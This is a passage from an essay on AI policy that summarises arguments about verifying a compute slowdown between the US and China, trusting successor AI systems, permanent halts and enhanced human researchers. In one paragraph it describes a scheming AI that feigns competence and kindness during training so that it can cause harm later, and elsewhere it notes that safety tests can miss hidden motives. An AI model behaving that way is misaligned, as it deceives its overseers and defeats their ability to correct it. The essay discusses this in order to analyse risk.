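An agreement to slow down would probably start with computer chips, because training frontier models requires huge numbers of them. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, as TSMC does in Taiwan, or the machines that produce them, as ASML does in the Netherlands. Inspectors could compare the chip factories' sales records with the chips they find in each data centre.

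They wouldn't have to find every chip. Suppose a training run needs $10^{26}$ calculations and each chip does $4\times10^{14}$ useful ones a second. The run would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, but about eight years on 1,000 hidden ones. A data centre with 100,000 chips might draw 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, which is hard to hide from satellites and the power company. One with 1,000 chips might need only 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary building.

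Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Carlsmith mentions proposals for chips that report their location, connect only to approved chips, or produce a trustworthy record of a training run. Engineers understand the basic techniques, but a country could try to tamper with any chip it owned, and no government has yet had to rely on such records from a rival.

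An agreement that required endorsable AI would be harder to verify than a cap on computing power. Inspectors would have to confirm that no reward from a later step had trained an earlier one, which they could do by reading the training software and rerunning short, randomly chosen stretches of training. They would also have to confirm that overseers had approved each step without knowing its results. Hardware can't record what a person knew, so this would take observers or very careful separation of staff.

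Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders stop and a hidden project has a share $c$ of their computing power, it catches up after

$$t=8\log_2\frac{1}{c}\ \text{months}$$

With 10 per cent of the leaders' computing power, this takes about 27 months, and with 1 per cent about 53. The true halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the 27 months could be as few as 17 or as many as 47. A pause would probably slow this progress by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, but automated research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a catastrophically dangerous AI, but he doubts it could stay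 confident for decades.

A country could also do secret research on better algorithms in ordinary offices. The Soviet Union was able to run a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against such weapons, because the treaty had no effective inspections. Carlsmith fears that surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret AI research everywhere would itself be very dangerous.

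The table gives a rough judgement of what each part of an agreement needs.

| Task | How far engineering can go now | What governments would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Far, using sales records and inspections | Disclosing what they own |
| Inspect data centres | Far, for large sites | Admitting foreign inspectors |
| Monitor training | Part of the way, since tampering remains a problem | Letting others see how they use their chips |
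| Find secret research on algorithms | Not far | Intrusive surveillance |
| Approve a stronger system | Part of the way, since safety tests can miss hidden motives | Showing rivals closely guarded methods |

Approving AI systems is harder between rival countries than within one. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without building AI itself. An international body that examined an American system would probably employ Chinese staff, and American officials would expect them to pass what they learned to China. Governments could avoid this by banning all further development, but then they would have no agreed way to build a safe successor.

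Existing agreements don't attempt any of this. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither has any means of verification or enforcement, though they might reduce the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding. At a second meeting, in China, Trump and Xi agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this.

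The American government might not have much to report through the channel. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI, though British developers release far fewer important models. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides responsibility among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise.

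Governments could begin counting chips and visiting large data centres using methods they already understand, so the first few years of a verified slowdown depend more on agreement than on new technology. Endorsable AI could help by checking records, looking for unexplained power use or designing chips that are harder to tamper with.

### Trusting a successor

If endorsable AI does its work in time, it could help people create a stronger system that they trust without approving each of its steps. Carlsmith is a leading proponent of this use of AI, building on Leike's idea of a minimal viable product for alignment. Endorsable AI would supply experimental evidence about a somewhat stronger system, and that system would then help people judge the next one.

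Carlsmith distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Before that point, people could let a trusted system work at full speed without approving every step, while they checked its output and intervened only when they found a problem. A hospital does something similar when it lets a new surgeon operate without a senior colleague in the room but continues to review her results.

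Unlike nearly all surgeons, a scheming AI might spend its training pretending to be competent and kind so that it can do harm later. Lermen argues in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that handing research to AI could lead to an irrecoverable alignment failure. He expects human oversight to break down as the amount of research grows, and capabilities to improve faster than alignment because each more capable system helps build the next.

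Lermen's prediction is plausible but not certain to come true. Anthropic's agents reduced several well-defined alignment failures very quickly, so researchers can automate some alignment work too. But a company deciding whether to trust a successor needs evidence about how the system will behave once nobody can correct it. Good scores on known failures fall far short of that, and such evidence is the hardest kind for people to judge.

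On this path, people don't need unendorsable competence until the successor has to do a task they couldn't judge even with an explanation, perhaps aligning an AI far more intelligent than itself. They have to decide to trust the successor before then, while they can still understand the evidence. If endorsable AI can't produce good enough evidence, people would have to rely on unendorsable competence to show that such competence is safe, and they would have no good reason to believe the answer.

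### Stopping for good

People could also use endorsable AI but never build its more powerful successor. Keep The Future Human, a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues for not building AGI and relying instead on "Tool AI", which people can control. A tool might be very capable at one task, or able to do a simple one by itself, but it wouldn't combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. Some endorsable systems would count as tools, but a research agent that could work on anything for weeks might not, even if overseers had approved every kind of step it learned.

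MIRI also wants a halt, but not necessarily a permanent one. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence one day if people could properly steer it, because it could greatly improve human welfare.

Carlsmith thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. More importantly, he doubts that people could maintain a permanent ban, since they would have to keep enforcing it against projects that needed fewer and fewer chips. A country or coalition strong enough to enforce the ban might also abuse its power, and democracies that obeyed it could fall behind dictatorships that didn't.

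Waiting also prolongs people's exposure to other dangers. Carlsmith assumes for illustration that civilisation faces a 0.1 per cent annual chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, and that safe superintelligence would remove this risk. Judged by civilisation's survival alone, another year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. For people alive today, about 0.75 per cent of whom die each year, the delay would have to lower it by closer to one point. He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily pass this test, because researchers could make the most obvious improvements first. An indefinite halt would eventually fail it if safety research stopped making progress.

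People wouldn't need unendorsable competence while a halt held. They would need it if a hidden project produced an AI that no defence they understood could stop, or if they ended the halt to gain the benefits of superintelligence and still couldn't align it using methods they could judge. In the first case, they might need it within days, with no trusted system ready to provide it.

### Better human judges

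People could become better at judging a stronger AI instead of trusting it. Yudkowsky and Soares, the main proponents of this path, want researchers more intelligent than today's geniuses to solve alignment during a halt. Yudkowsky hopes such people would stop expecting a plan to work when it might not. Enhanced judges would raise the endorsement limit directly, because an AI trained on their approval could learn methods that nobody today would recognise as good.

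Carlsmith objects mainly to how long this would take. Researchers would have to find a way to enhance human brains and then create the enhanced people, who would still have to do the alignment research at the speed of biological thought. He expects this to take more than a decade. By the estimate above, a hidden project with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power would catch up in less than five years. So this path needs a much longer halt than he thinks governments could verify.

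Whole brain emulation, which means copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer, could avoid part of the delay. An emulated researcher could think much faster than a person, and developers could run thousands of copies. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still quite far away, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large effort might speed it up considerably. Endorsable AI could do much of the tracing of connections in brain scans, since biologists could check samples of its work. Experiments on living tissue would still be limited by the speed of biological processes.

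Enhanced or emulated people might also seek power for themselves. They would probably share more of our motives than an AI would, but intelligent people with human motives have not always used power well. Carlsmith points out that the usual arguments for expecting AI to seek power also apply to people.

Enhanced judges would need competence they couldn't endorse only if alignment were too hard even for them. Everyone else would start depending on competence they couldn't endorse much earlier, as soon as the judges approved a method that ordinary experts couldn't assess even after a good explanation. Governments would then have to decide whether to act on the word of a few people whose reasoning nobody else could follow.
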